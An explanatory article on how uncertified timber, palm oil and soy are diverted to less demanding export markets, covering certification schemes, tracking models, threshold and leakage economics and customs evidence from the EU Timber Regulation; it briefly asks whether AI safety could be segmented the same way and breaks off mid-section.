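# Diversion of uncertified timber, palm oil and soy to less demanding export markets, and whether AI safety could be sold the same way

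## What is diversion, and how can one commodity be sold under two standards?

Palm oil, soy and tropical timber are bulk commodities whose production has cleared or degraded a great deal of forest. Some buyers, many of them in Europe, want proof that what they buy did not come from newly cleared land or a badly run logging concession. Many others ask only about price and quality. An exporter who sells to both kinds of buyer can satisfy them without changing how anything is produced, by sending the goods that meet the stricter standard to the buyers who want proof and selling the rest to the others.

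Sellers usually prove to buyers that a product or producer meets a published standard through certification, which is an independent check. A demanding market is a country or group of buyers that refuses goods that fail the standard or pays less for them, while a less demanding market accepts the same goods without asking whether they meet it. Segmentation, sometimes called supply chain divergence, means supplying the two markets from different sources or with different versions of a product. Companies in the commodity trade have done this for decades. AI companies could in principle do the same by selling a model with strong safeguards to cautious customers and one with weaker safeguards to everyone else.

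### A refused cargo

In a hypothetical case, a ship loads 60,000 tonnes of soybeans in northern Brazil, all grown on land that a farmer cleared in 2022. A crushing plant in Spain turns the cargo down because it has promised its customers deforestation-free soy. A plant in China that has made no such promise buys it, perhaps for a few dollars a tonne less.

The sale to China is **diversion**, which means that a seller takes goods a demanding market refuses and sells them in a less demanding one. Diversion describes what a seller does with particular goods, so we cannot tell from it alone what happens to forests.

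The Spanish plant still needs beans. Suppose it buys 60,000 tonnes from a farm that has grown soy on the same fields since the 1990s and used to sell to China. The two buyers have swapped suppliers. This is **reshuffling**, a change in who buys from whom while production stays the same. Spain's record is now clean and China's is a little worse, but both farms still grow the same beans on the same land.

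Suppose the refusal means that the farmer who cleared land in 2022 gets a poor price and drops his plan to clear another 1,000 hectares. World demand for soy is unchanged, though, so the price elsewhere rises slightly, and a farmer in Bolivia clears 400 hectares that he would otherwise have left alone. Those 400 hectares are **leakage**, which is harmful production that is prevented in one place and appears in another. People sometimes use the word for reshuffling too, but reshuffling alone doesn't stop anyone from clearing land, while leakage undoes part of a reduction that did happen.

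**Additionality** is the change in production that would not have happened without the buyers' demand or the law. In the Bolivian case, it is 1,000 − 400 = 600 hectares of forest left standing. If a refusal prevents P hectares of clearing among the farms it affects and causes L hectares elsewhere, its additionality is P − L and its leakage rate is L/P, which is 40% in the Bolivian case. In pure reshuffling, P is zero, so there is no clearing to displace.

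Nobody observes P, because it depends on what the farmer would have done if the Spanish plant had taken his beans. If he would have dropped the plan anyway because the soil was poor, P is zero. The plant's books record 60,000 tonnes of clean soy in either case. A company can therefore report truthfully that it has removed deforestation from its supply chain without knowing whether it has prevented any.

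In the best recent example of such a refusal, the EU turned away soybean meal (the protein feed left after crushing) from Brazil and Argentina in spring 2026 because it contained a genetic modification that the EU had not approved, a reason unrelated to forests. USDA's *Oilseeds* (2026), the May edition of a monthly circular from the US Department of Agriculture, reports that the price of American meal jumped in late April while South American meal briefly fell. Meal from every origin then got cheaper because crushers everywhere expected to produce plenty. The circular does not trace where the refused cargoes went, so it does not prove diversion, but prices moved as one would expect if European buyers had rushed to American sellers and South American sellers had needed to attract other buyers. In the same edition, USDA raised its estimate of the EU's meal imports for the year slightly, by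 150,000 tonnes, so the refusals seem to have reduced Europe's supply very little.

### Three certification schemes

Soy grown on cleared rainforest looks like any other soy, so buyers who want to refuse it cannot recognise it by sight. Certification schemes exist to supply the missing information.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which covers timber and paper, is the oldest of the three schemes discussed here. Environmental groups, timber companies, foresters and representatives of indigenous peoples founded it in Toronto in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, which have equal weight. The FSC allows logging but requires forest managers to obey the law, respect the rights of workers and indigenous peoples, log no faster than the forest can sustain and protect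 areas of high conservation value. With narrow exceptions, it also bars converting natural forest to plantations. Auditors check the forest and, separately, the companies that own the wood between the forest and the finished, labelled product.

Palm oil followed a decade later. *Seeing the forest through the palms* (Ostfeld and Reiner) traces the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) to an idea that the conservation organisation WWF developed in 2001. In August 2003 WWF signed a statement of intent in Kuala Lumpur with Unilever, the retailers Sainsbury's and Migros, the oil processor Aarhus, the Malaysian Palm Oil Association and the plantation company Golden Hope. *Palm oil prices and sustainability* (Voora, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2023) dates the RSPO's founding to 2004. RSPO members adopted a full standard for growers in November 2007.

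The RSPO has since tightened its forest rule. The 2013 version required that plantings since November 2005 had not replaced primary forest or areas needed to protect high conservation values. Growers could still clear much logged and regrown forest. According to Ostfeld and Reiner, the 2018 version says that land clearing must not cause any deforestation, and it adds protection for forests that store a lot of carbon. "RSPO-certified" has therefore meant different things in different years, which matters when interpreting studies of what certification achieved.

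The Round Table on Responsible Soy (RTRS) began in Zürich in 2006. Its founders were the Brazilian soy company Amaggi, the retailer Coop, Unilever, WWF, the southern Brazilian family farmers' federation Fetraf-Sul, and a Dutch development organisation. RTRS's *What is the Round Table on Responsible Soy Association* names that organisation as Solidaridad in one entry of its history and as Cordaid in another. On paper, the RTRS rule for land is strict. It requires third-party verification of zero deforestation and zero conversion, which extends protection to savannah and other non-forest natural vegetation. RTRS also sets labour and social requirements.

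The RTRS is also small. Its growers produced 6.8 million tonnes of certified soy in 2024, according to its *Final Report* on its 2025 conference, which puts certified soy at 2.8% of world production. The share is about 1.6% when measured against the 428 million tonnes that USDA counts for 2024/25. *Sustainability certification of soy*, from the Thünen Institute, a German federal research body, cites a similar figure, 3% of Brazil's soy land. It concludes that certified soy is the exception on the world market and would have to be the norm to stop the conversion of natural land. A grower who fails the standard therefore has plenty of other customers.

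### Four ways to keep track

Certified palm oil is chemically the same as any other palm oil, so someone has to track it from the plantation to the finished product. RSPO recognises four ways of doing this, which differ in how closely the certificate must be tied to the physical oil.

Under **identity preserved**, the oil comes from a single certified source and stays separate from all other oil throughout the supply chain. A soap maker who buys it can claim the soap contains certified oil and can trace that oil to its mill and plantation.

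Traders may mix **segregated** oil from many certified sources, but they may not add uncertified oil. RSPO's *Segregated and Identity Preserved Supply Chain Models* extends that separation through shipping, storage and further processing. The soap maker can still claim that its oil is certified, but can no longer say which plantation grew it. Both models cost money, because a refinery that also handles ordinary oil needs a second set of tanks or has to clean its tanks between batches.

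**Mass balance** removes the need for a second set of tanks. A refinery buys 30 tonnes of certified oil and 70 tonnes of ordinary oil and pours all of it into one tank. It may then sell 30 tonnes as mass-balance certified oil, say to a food company in Hamburg, and the other 70 without any label, say to a wholesaler in Mumbai. Certified sales must not exceed certified purchases, and an auditor checks the ledger. Both buyers receive the same mixture, in which 30% of the oil came from certified plantations. The Hamburg company can truthfully claim that its purchase supports certified production, but not that the oil in its biscuits came from a certified plantation.

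**Book and claim** removes the last physical link between the certificate and the oil. A certified grower sells 1,000 tonnes of oil to the nearest buyer as ordinary oil, and separately sells credits for 1,000 tonnes to a shampoo maker in Switzerland. The shampoo maker keeps buying ordinary oil from its usual supplier. RSPO describes the credits as offsetting the uncertified oil the buyer uses. They allow the company to claim only that it has paid certified growers for a volume equal to what it consumed, and the oil in its shampoo may come from anywhere, including land cleared last year.

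Other schemes work similarly. Soy growers under the RTRS can sell their beans through segregated or mass-balance chains, or sell credits on an online platform to companies that use soy products (RTRS, 2022). The FSC has a "Mix" label for products that combine certified wood with other material, but any uncertified virgin wood has to pass a check meant to exclude illegal logging and some other unacceptable sources.

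The schemes have a reasonable defence of these practices. A village of smallholders may have no certified mill within reach, and oil palm fruit has to reach a mill within about a day of harvest. Under strict segregation, those growers could never sell anything as certified, however well they farmed. Credits let them earn something for farming well anyway. RSPO similarly defends mass balance as flexibility that gives growers better access to international markets. If the aim is to pay people for farming well, it hardly matters whether the oil that reaches Switzerland is the oil they produced.

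That defence works only if the payment changes what growers do, and sales figures give reason to doubt that it does. Voora and colleagues report that only about half of the crude palm oil produced to the RSPO standard in 2019 was sold as certified, rising to more than 64% by 2021. The rest was sold as conventional oil. A European company that decides to buy only certified oil can therefore fill its order from existing certified growers, without any plantation changing its practices. The surplus is proportionally larger in soy. RTRS growers produced 6.8 million tonnes in 2024, but RTRS reports physical sales of only 900,000 tonnes, which was double the previous year's figure. Nearly six million tonnes of beans that met the standard must have been shipped as ordinary soy, whether or not anyone bought the credits.

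The choice of tracking model strongly affects diversion. If a buyer insists on segregated goods, the exporter has to sort them and send the rest elsewhere. If the buyer accepts mass balance or credits, the exporter can supply Hamburg and Mumbai from one tank, and oil from cleared land can go to Europe without being diverted. Some buyers want clean goods and others want to fund clean farming, but the schemes sell to both under one name. The EU Deforestation Regulation requires the goods themselves to be clean, and WWF Germany's *EUDR Compliant Plus Summary* notes that the RTRS has added an optional tracking model to match.

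### How much of the market asks

How much an exporter can divert depends on the size of the markets that don't require certification. The shares below use USDA's May 2026 estimates of import tonnage for the 2025/26 marketing year. India's soybean figure, 200,000 tonnes, comes from the March circular, USDA (2026).

| Share of world imports, 2025/26 | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | 8% | 10% | 21% |
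| Soybeans | 7% | 61% | 0.1% |
| Soybean meal | 24% | 0.2% | net exporter |

Soy has two rows because Europe buys more of it as meal than as beans, while China imports beans and crushes them at home. Counting only beans would understate Europe's importance. By combined weight of beans and meal, the EU takes about 13% of world imports and China about 42%.

Timber cannot be summarized in a single line like this because customs offices count logs, sawn wood, plywood, pulp and furniture separately, some by volume and some by weight. A country can also trade a lot of one product and little of another. China is the largest importer of raw logs and also a major exporter of the plywood and furniture its factories make from wood.

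In palm oil, the demanding market is Europe, which buys the most certified oil but a small and shrinking share of palm oil as a whole. According to an estimate in EPOA, IDH and RSPO's *Sustainable Palm Oil* (2022), Europe, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland, accounted for 45% of the world's use of RSPO-certified palm oil. Western Europe was the leading consumer of Southeast Asian palm oil from the 1960s until the early 2000s, according to Ostfeld and Reiner. More recently, USDA figures show that the EU's imports fell from 5.2 million tonnes in 2021/22 to 3.5 million in 2025/26, while the world total rose slightly. USDA forecasts EU imports of 3.2 million tonnes for 2026/27.

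## When does selective buying change production, and when does it only change who buys what?

The EU buys 8% of the world's palm oil imports. Refusing some of that oil might change how plantations operate, or it might change nothing. The outcome depends largely on how much palm oil met the standard before European buyers began to ask for it.

### The threshold test

*Local Solutions to Global Problems* (Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram, 2008) uses fish to show how selective buying can leave production unchanged. Suppose California eats 10% of the world's sea bass and bans the sale of any caught unsustainably. If more than 10% of the world's catch is already sustainable, sellers can send those fish to California and the rest elsewhere. The ban may change which fish Californians eat, but every boat can keep fishing as before. A boycott fails for the same reason when enough other customers don't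 care about the cause and buy what the boycotters refuse.

More generally, let S be the supply that already meets a standard, whether or not anyone has certified it, and let D be the demand of buyers who insist on it. If D is no larger than S, reshuffling can satisfy those buyers and production need not change. If D is larger than S, they must either go without or pay some producers to convert:

supply that must convert = max(0, D − S)

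This result holds strictly only if buyers elsewhere are indifferent between the two kinds of goods and finding new trading partners costs nothing. In practice, finding new partners always costs something, so the following example, which uses invented numbers, includes a cost for keeping the goods apart.

Suppose that farmers grow 100 million tonnes (Mt) of a crop each year and that 30 Mt come from land that meets a no-clearing standard, so S = 30. Keeping compliant crops separate from the rest costs $5 a tonne. Buyers in the demanding market want only 10 Mt, and the other 20 Mt of compliant crops must sell at the ordinary price. Compliant growers therefore compete for the 10 Mt of orders, which pushes the premium down to about $5 a tonne. The buyers pay an extra $50 million a year, all of which goes on separate silos, inspections and paperwork. Because growers earn nothing extra, no one switches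 to compliant production, and what is grown and where stays the same.

If more buyers insist on the standard and D rises to 45 Mt, the existing compliant supply covers only 30 Mt. The other 15 Mt must come from growers who would otherwise have failed the standard. If their compliance avoids 150,000 hectares of clearing and 45% of that clearing moves elsewhere, the net reduction in clearing is 150,000 − 67,500 = 82,500 hectares.

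Raising D from 10 to 30 Mt spares no land, but the next 15 Mt spare all 82,500 hectares. A company that starts insisting on clean crops when D is 20 Mt therefore spares no land that year, although it brings D closer to the threshold for companies that join later.

Prices give some indication of which side of the threshold a market is on. If conversion costs a grower $20 a tonne, the premium must reach about $25 before anyone converts. Growers of the original 30 Mt collect that premium too, and after separation costs they make an extra $600 million a year without changing how they farm. This is an expensive way to protect forest, but the premium is visible. A premium that stays close to the cost of separation suggests that D has not passed S, unless conversion is very cheap.

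Both soy and palm oil are below the threshold, according to the certification schemes' own sales figures. Physical demand would have had to grow more than sevenfold to use up the certified supply of RTRS soy in 2024, and by roughly half to use up the supply of RSPO palm oil in 2021. Both calculations understate S because they leave out farms that would pass an audit but have never asked for one. A standard that bars only recent clearing also starts with a very large S, since every older field passes.

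### Where leakage comes in

According to Bushnell and colleagues, rules that bind producers tend to cause leakage, for example when a factory relocates to escape them, while rules that bind buyers tend to cause reshuffling.

American electricity had both problems. Ten northeastern and mid-Atlantic states planned to cap carbon emissions from power plants within their borders. Modellers projected that for every 100 tonnes these plants cut, plants in states without a cap would emit 18 to 27 tonnes more. California imported much of its power, and most of its electricity emissions came from plants outside the state, so it considered counting the emissions from all the power its utilities bought, wherever it was generated.

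That would have made reshuffling easy. California expected to need about 340 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, and the study took the 1990 level of emissions, about 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, as the target. Western plants that emit no carbon, mainly dams and nuclear stations, had produced 265 terawatt-hours in 2004. If California's utilities had bought all of it, generating the other 75 terawatt-hours would have emitted only about 30 million tonnes. California could have beaten the target by signing different contracts, while the coal plants it dropped sold their power to its neighbours.

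Bushnell and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since California could not realistically have bought the output of every dam in the West. But they ran another version that excluded the largest source of federally owned hydropower, and still concluded that California was too small a part of the western market to change much with a carbon cap alone.

Under renewable energy quotas, D was larger than S, although the buyers and the grid were the same as under the carbon cap. By 2008, 27 states and the District of Columbia required utilities to get a share of their power from renewable sources, often 15% or more. Only California and Maine generated more than 10% of their power that way. Utilities could not meet the quotas by swapping suppliers, because the plants they needed did not exist yet.

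Leakage can also work through prices. If the demanding market really does consume less of a dirty good, the good gets cheaper elsewhere and people there buy more of it, which offsets some of the reduction. This tends to happen only above the threshold. Below it, reshuffling absorbs the whole effort, so prices don't change and nobody elsewhere has a reason to buy more.

### When a label sells more of both products

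So far we have assumed that people buy the same total amount and that some of them only become more selective. Mattoo and Singh (1994), in *Eco-Labeling*, consider what happens if a label makes people buy more. They divide consumers into those who are concerned about the environment and those who are not. They conclude that a label can raise sales of products made by environmentally unfriendly methods as well as friendly ones, because it increases demand for the friendly products.

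This can happen with the same imaginary crop. Before the label, concerned consumers buy only 10 Mt because they cannot tell which farms are friendly. With the label, they want 14 Mt, which friendly farms can easily supply from the 30 Mt they grow. But total demand is now 104 Mt, and farmers grow only 100 Mt at the current price. The price rises by, say, 2%, and every farmer grows 2% more. Friendly output rises from 30 to 30.6 Mt and unfriendly output from 70 to 71.4 Mt, even though the concerned consumers buy only friendly crops.

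The extra 4 Mt must be new consumption. If it came from people who switched from the ordinary crop to the friendly one, total demand would stay at 100 Mt and prices would not move. Concerned consumers must also start out buying less than friendly farms grow. If they had been buying 40 Mt of the unlabelled mixture, they would all turn to the friendly farms once there was a label, and unfriendly farms would have 70 Mt to sell to people who want only 60 Mt. The unfriendly price would fall and those farms would shrink, as the label's designers intended.

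So the perverse result is a risk mainly where demanding buyers are few and compliant supply is plentiful, as in soy. *Eco-Labelling, the Environment and International Trade* (Mattoo and Singh, 1997) sets out the conditions under which a label helps the environment and proposes an empirical test for them.

Later models support similar warnings through different mechanisms. *Information Disclosure Policies* (Uchida, 2007) models two firms selling to consumers who differ in how much they care about pollution. Without a label, neither firm can prove that it does better than the legal minimum, so both only meet it. With a label, one firm cleans up and charges more, while the other cuts its price and attracts people who previously bought nothing.

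As a made-up example, suppose each item causes 12 units of pollution if the firm does nothing, the law requires firms to remove 1 unit and the label requires them to remove 2. Uchida's equations then imply that the unlabelled product gets 14% cheaper, total sales rise by 7% and total pollution rises by about 1%. If each item caused 8 units instead of 12, the same label would reduce total pollution by about 2%.

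In Uchida's model, a label always reduces total pollution if it requires firms to remove at least a quarter of the pollution each item would otherwise cause, provided that one firm finds the label worth having. A ban on all clearing is much stricter than that. But the model assumes that no supply complies at the outset, so any labelled sale requires a firm to clean up, and reshuffling cannot occur. This assumption fits a new pollution filter better than it fits soy, because much of the land used for soy would already pass.

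Bougherara, Grolleau and Thiébaut (2003) warn in *Can Labelling Policies Do More Harm Than Good?* that a cleaner product could increase total damage if consumers feel less guilty and buy more of it. In their example, consumers buy 100 units of a product that each do 0.5 units of damage, for a total of 50. A version that does 0.4 units of damage then replaces it at the same price. If consumers now buy 130 units, total damage rises to 52. The break-even point is 125 units, or 25% more than before. Few people seem likely to eat 25% more margarine because its palm oil is certified, so this seems a minor concern for the commodities here.

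Mattoo and Singh also made a more important omission, the cost of the label itself. *On the Interaction of Eco-Labeling and Trade* (Mason, 2018) adds this cost to a model with two countries. If certification is expensive enough, no firm applies. At intermediate costs, some environmentally friendly firms in the exporting country sell their goods at home without a label.

Certified supply can be much smaller than the supply that meets the standard. When demand for certified goods rises, the first growers to become certified may be those who already met it, who pay for an audit and collect a premium. Certified land can grow rapidly during this period without any farm changing its practices.

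### The Brussels Effect

More hopefully, a producer may find working to two standards so inconvenient that it applies the stricter one to everything, including goods for customers who never asked for it. Bushnell and colleagues also describe a tipping point at which a jurisdiction is large enough that an industry finds it cheaper to make all its output comply.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known account of how this happens with European rules. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that market forces alone can spread EU rules around the world, without any treaty and without other governments' consent. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions:

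- The jurisdiction has a large market that exporters want to keep.
- It has the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them, including by shutting out firms that break them.
- It prefers strict rules, so that a firm that follows them will usually satisfy everyone else's.
- It regulates something that cannot easily leave. European shoppers stay in Europe whatever the rules on food are, while capital can move to another financial centre.
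- The exporter's production or conduct is non-divisible, which means that the law, the technology or the cost prevents it from keeping different standards for different markets.

The importance of a market's size depends on the exporter's alternatives. The more easily an exporter can divert its goods to third markets or sell more at home, the less it needs the regulated market. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars, which had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in the EU. Korean and Japanese firms with large European sales adapted to it.

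Whether a firm that complies in Europe also complies elsewhere depends on whether it can operate differently in different markets. Sometimes the law prevents this. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies had to abandon the deal everywhere, because they could not merge in America and remain separate in Europe. More often, the obstacle is cost. The chemical company Dow decided to make all its products comply with the EU's chemicals law wherever it sold them. A firm that can cheaply treat each market differently has no such reason to raise its standards elsewhere. Film distributors release DVDs with different region codes, and an employer can give its workers long holidays in Germany and short ones in Texas. Marco Almada writes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025) that such a business could "simply create separate product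 lines".

A little arithmetic shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose that a firm sells a share x of its output in the demanding market, that compliance costs c per tonne and that keeping compliant goods apart costs s per tonne. Working to two standards costs x(c + s) per tonne of total output. Applying the strict standard to everything costs c. The single standard is therefore cheaper when

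x > c / (c + s)

If compliance costs $20 and separation costs $5, the firm will raise its standard everywhere only if it sells more than 80% of its output in the demanding market. If the costs are reversed, the threshold falls to 20%.

The EU takes about 13% of world imports of soybeans and meal by weight. If an exporter sends that share of its output to Europe, keeping compliant soy separate would have to cost nearly seven times as much per tonne as compliance before it became worthwhile to meet the EU standard for all its output. For palm oil, the EU's share is 8%, and separation would have to cost more than eleven times as much as compliance.

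One of Bradford's own farming cases comes close to meeting the condition. American growers of genetically modified crops could in principle raise one variety for Europe and another for everyone else. They would have to keep the fields far enough apart to stop pollen drifting between them, then use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers all the way to the customer. Some growers decided this was too much trouble and planted only EU-approved varieties.

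Deforestation-free soy is easier to keep separate than unmodified crops. Pollen from a modified crop can contaminate a neighboring field, but beans from a newly cleared farm don't affect those on an older farm nearby. Suppliers only need to keep the two apart after harvest, and buyers who accept mass balance or credits don't require even that.

### A sector can divide when no firm does

The arithmetic above also overstates the Brussels Effect, because it considers one firm that serves both markets. Drawing on a study of Brazilian soy, Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor (2024) point out in *Supply chain divergence challenges a ‘Brussels effect’* that different producers can serve different customers. The sector as a whole then works to two standards while each producer works to one.

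Specialisation of this kind makes s close to zero on the farm, because a farmer with old fields sells everything to Europe, a farmer on the forest frontier sells everything to China, and neither needs a second silo. We therefore can't infer much about whether an industry will converge on one standard from evidence that individual companies dislike running two. Sharma and Villoria (2025) find the corresponding pattern in *Costly Regulation, Minimal Results*. When they add the cost of complying with the EU's deforestation law to Europe-bound shipments in a trade model, South American soy exports shift towards other markets, mainly China.

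A defender of Bradford could reply that farmers seldom sell directly to Spain or China. A few multinational traders dominate Brazil's soy exports, and beans from many farms mix in their silos. If these traders found it expensive to keep the beans apart, the sector would be hard to divide even though its farms were not. This seems right, so we should look for non-divisibility at the narrowest point of the supply chain. But a large trader can dedicate whole silos or ports to one kind of bean, which a small one could not afford.

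### What weakens the test

The threshold test compares supply and demand at a single moment, but markets grow. Suppose farmers must produce another 20 Mt to meet rising world demand. Some will choose between clearing forest and ploughing up old pasture, and the prospect of European sales may lead them to choose pasture even if today's compliant supply exceeds Europe's needs. If demand from insistent buyers grows faster than compliant supply, D will eventually overtake S. Growth in the less demanding markets doesn't help D overtake S, and it gives sellers more outlets for the goods that insistent buyers refuse.

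Some of today's compliant supply, S, may exist because growers once converted in the hope of a premium, and they might return to their old practices if the demanding buyers left. The test shows what one more tonne of demand would do now, not what all the demand so far has achieved, so a surplus of certified oil does not prove that certification never changed how a plantation was run.

Contracts and geography reduce the usable S, so demanding buyers may have to pay for conversion sooner than they would if all of S were available. In the American electricity case, power from federal dams went to favoured classes of customer who might have found it hard to resell. A soy farm with a perfect record is of little use to a Spanish crusher if the farmer has promised his next five harvests to someone else, or if the only affordable route to port leads to a terminal that mixes all the soy it receives.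 Many of these obstacles are temporary, however, because contracts expire and redirecting shipments usually costs less than relocating production.

Buyers who want to protect their reputation may care even about crops they don't buy. A supermarket may refuse to deal with a trader that sells crops from cleared land to anyone, in which case sending those beans to China no longer helps the trader. Bradford lists protecting a uniform global brand among the reasons to keep one standard. This pressure works best on companies that shoppers have heard of. Most soy reaches people as chicken or pork, and palm oil goes unnoticed in biscuits and soap, so the companies that trade them have less to fear from a scandal than a chocolate maker.

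Firms can easily reshuffle who buys what if keeping compliant and non-compliant goods separate is cheap, but if it is expensive, some will make all their production compliant and others will give up on the demanding market. Open Access Government's *A comprehensive overview of the EU deforestation regulation* (2025) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's deforestation rules might cost about 1% of the value of cocoa, which is small next to ordinary price swings. It adds that European buyers may have to pay more than the world price to stop exporters from selling elsewhere. A 1% premium could well pay for sorting and tracing cocoa from old farms, but it seems unlikely to persuade a farmer to give up a new field.

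## What happened to timber when Europe asked for proof?

In March 2013 the EU Timber Regulation banned illegally logged wood from the EU market. It aimed to curb illegal logging and increase demand for legal timber, according to Forest Trends' *How is the European Union Timber Regulation Impacting Industry Due Diligence* (2021). Importers had to carry out due diligence by finding out where their wood came from and judging the risk that it was cut illegally. The United States had extended its Lacey Act to illegal timber in 2008, and Australia passed a similar law in 2012.

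These laws require much less than certification does. Wood is legal if the logger obeyed the rules of the country where the tree grew, even if those rules protect the forest badly. Most traded wood probably met this standard already. *Legality Constraints* (Masiero, Pettenella and Cerutti, 2015) collects estimates that 16–19% of the EU's timber imports were illegal, against 20–26% of China's and 17% of India's. On those figures, Europe had to replace less than a fifth of what it bought, and Asian importers were already buying plenty of legal wood that could go to Europe instead. The threshold test therefore predicts reshuffling. The main obstacle is paperwork, since legal wood can lack the documents to prove it is legal.

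### Twelve years of customs records

Masiero and his co-authors asked whether the new laws were creating a dual market, with documented timber going to rich countries and the rest to emerging economies. They used about 195,000 records from the UN's trade database to compare who imported how much tropical logs, sawn wood, veneer (thin sheets of wood) and plywood each year from 2001 to 2013. World trade in the four products fell by 13% in volume but rose by almost 5% in value.

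| Tropical timber imports | 2001, million m³ | 2013, million m³ | Change in volume | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, US and Australia | 6.8 | 3.4 | −51% | −30% |
| China | 3.5 | 2.5 | −30% | +39% |
| India | 0.5 | 2.0 | +312% | +507% |

Most of the wood that the EU, the US and Australia stopped buying did not turn up in another country's imports of the same products. Together they bought 3.4 million cubic metres less in 2013 than in 2001. China and India together bought only about 0.5 million more, with India accounting for all of the increase, and imports by the rest of the world barely changed. China and India's share of the five markets' combined imports rose from 37% to 57%, mainly because the other three bought less.

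Some of the timber was probably sold in the countries where it was cut. Brazil and Indonesia had become large consumers of their own timber, and Masiero and colleagues describe growing domestic and regional markets in Central Africa, many of them supplied by informal and illegal chainsaw loggers. Selling undocumented wood domestically is also diversion, but customs officers don't record it. Some wood left the tropics as furniture, which the four categories exclude, and some trees may not have been cut.

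The strongest evidence of diversion comes from logs, especially those from countries that were implementing voluntary partnership agreements with the EU. Under these agreements, a producing country builds a system for checking that timber is legal and can eventually license its exports to Europe. The EU's share of these countries' log sales to the six importers studied (the five in the table and Vietnam) fell from 51% to 10%, and by 2013 China's share was 73%.

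Even here the shares are misleading, because China came to dominate the trade while buying slightly less wood than before. The published percentages imply that for every 100 cubic metres of logs these countries sold to the six importers in 2001, about 51 went to Europe, 47 to China and 3 to India. By 2013 total sales had fallen to 58 cubic metres, of which about 6 went to Europe, 42 to China and 10 to India.

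This doesn't rule out diversion, because China might have bought even less if Europeans had kept competing for the same logs. But prices also fit poorly with the idea that exporters offloaded onto Asia large amounts of timber that Europe no longer wanted. That should have held prices down, yet the average price China paid for tropical timber rose from about $210 per cubic metre in 2001 to $420 in 2013.

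### What else could explain it?

The Timber Regulation applied only in the last ten months of the data. European traders might have reacted early, after the EU adopted it in 2010, but rich countries' imports were already falling before the 2008 financial crisis and fell faster after it. Masiero and colleagues think the crisis was probably the main cause of the shift, since it reduced timber consumption more in rich countries, where construction slumped. Meanwhile, incomes were rising in China and India, whose own forests could not meet the demand for wood.

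Masiero and colleagues find that diversion is fairly clear for logs, less clear for sawn wood, and not visible for veneer and plywood. Both groups of importers cut their purchases of tropical plywood by just over half. The crisis and Asian growth could explain why Asia's share rose, but not why logs moved so much more than the other products. The legality laws don't explain that difference either, because they covered all four.

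Producing countries' own policies fit this pattern better. Many required loggers to process more wood at home, and some banned log exports altogether, as Gabon did in 2010. European companies also moved sawmills to the tropics to save on wages. Europe then needed fewer logs, while Chinese mills still wanted as many as they could get. The plywood figures are weaker evidence against diversion than they seem, because China had built up its own plywood industry and was unlikely to buy what Europe refused.

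European buyers were also giving up tropical wood for reasons unrelated to proof. Plastics and laminates replaced veneer, and plywood makers offered Russian birch and Brazilian eucalyptus. EU import duties on Malaysian plywood rose from 3.5% to 7%. Any of these changes would cut European imports of both legal and illegal tropical timber.

Masiero and colleagues conclude only that diversion might have occurred. Their method compares trends and cannot separate the effect of a law from other changes in the same years. They plausibly suggest that a law could cause diversion because small firms can't afford the paperwork. One Italian importer cut the number of wood species it bought from 120 to 25 in a year and blamed the cost of due diligence. A small exporter facing similar costs might sell to a larger one that can handle the documents, or stop selling to Europe.

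### Gabon and the Congo turned to China first

Central African exporters had begun to shift away from the European market long before the Timber Regulation. *A short analysis on the stricter European regulations on tropical hardwood imports* (Roda, Arets and Lim, 2007) reports that the Republic of Congo sent more than 80% of its timber exports to Europe in the late 1990s and less than 15% a few years later. Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire still sent over 60%. Both had well-developed sawmilling industries, and European shareholders owned much of their forest sectors.

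Roda and his co-authors argue that stricter European rules divert trade to countries with lower standards. But in those years the rules amounted to little more than a 2003 EU action plan and new purchasing policies for public bodies in Denmark and Britain, which can hardly explain Congo's turn to Asia. Their more convincing point is that European buyers already demanded particular species, packaging and delivery times, while Asian buyers paid less but had fewer requirements. They also estimate that Europe used only 3–6% of the world's tropical timber, once they count what producing countries use themselves.

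*What Happens When the Market Shifts to China?* (Kaplinsky, Terheggen and Tijaja, 2010) compares Chinese and European buyers of Gabonese timber, using interviews Terheggen carried out in Gabon in 2008 and 2009. Chinese buyers wanted low prices and large volumes, and were relaxed about species and quality. European buyers wanted a narrow range of species, carefully cut, and increasingly asked for certificates of legality or sustainability, the latter mostly from the FSC. Chinese buyers required neither kind of certificate. By 2006 China was buying more than three times as much Gabonese wood as France, the former colonial power, for roughly the same total price.

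Kaplinsky, Terheggen and Tijaja conclude that the change of market led to "a collapse in the standards required of producers". *China as a Final Market* (2011), their published article, pairs this finding with a similar study of Thai cassava. The finding about what buyers demand seems solid, but it doesn't show that China bought wood Europe had refused for lack of a certificate. Masiero and colleagues note that the logs West and Central Africa sends to Asia are often too low-grade to sell anywhere else. If so, China gave loggers a reason to cut trees that no European buyer would have wanted under any law. That could be worse for the forest than diversion, which involves trees that someone would have cut anyway.

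Gabon's own government changed the timber trade more abruptly than any foreign buyer did. It had told companies to process at least 75% of their wood at home by 2012, but in 2007 they still exported 87% of it as raw logs. In 2010 the government banned all exports of raw logs.

Certified loggers in the region also faced a shrinking market among their best customers. *Potential Causes of the Contraction of the Demand*, a paper from the French agricultural research institute CIRAD, puts the EU's share of internationally traded tropical timber at about a quarter in 2007 and about 10% in 2013. CIRAD names the financial crisis, which made consumers less willing to pay extra, as one possible cause. It also set out to test whether the Timber Regulation had reduced demand for FSC-certified tropical wood. That could happen if buyers who once paid for a certificate to protect their reputation decided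 that legal wood was good enough.

### What changed after March 2013

To measure the Regulation's effect, we need to know what Europe would have imported without it. *Impacts of the FLEGT action plan and the EU timber regulation* (2021), a study from the EU's Joint Research Centre, uses American oak to estimate this. (FLEGT, the 2003 action plan, stands for Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade.) Tropical hardwood and oak go into many of the same products, so a building slump should affect both, but American oak carries little risk of illegal logging.

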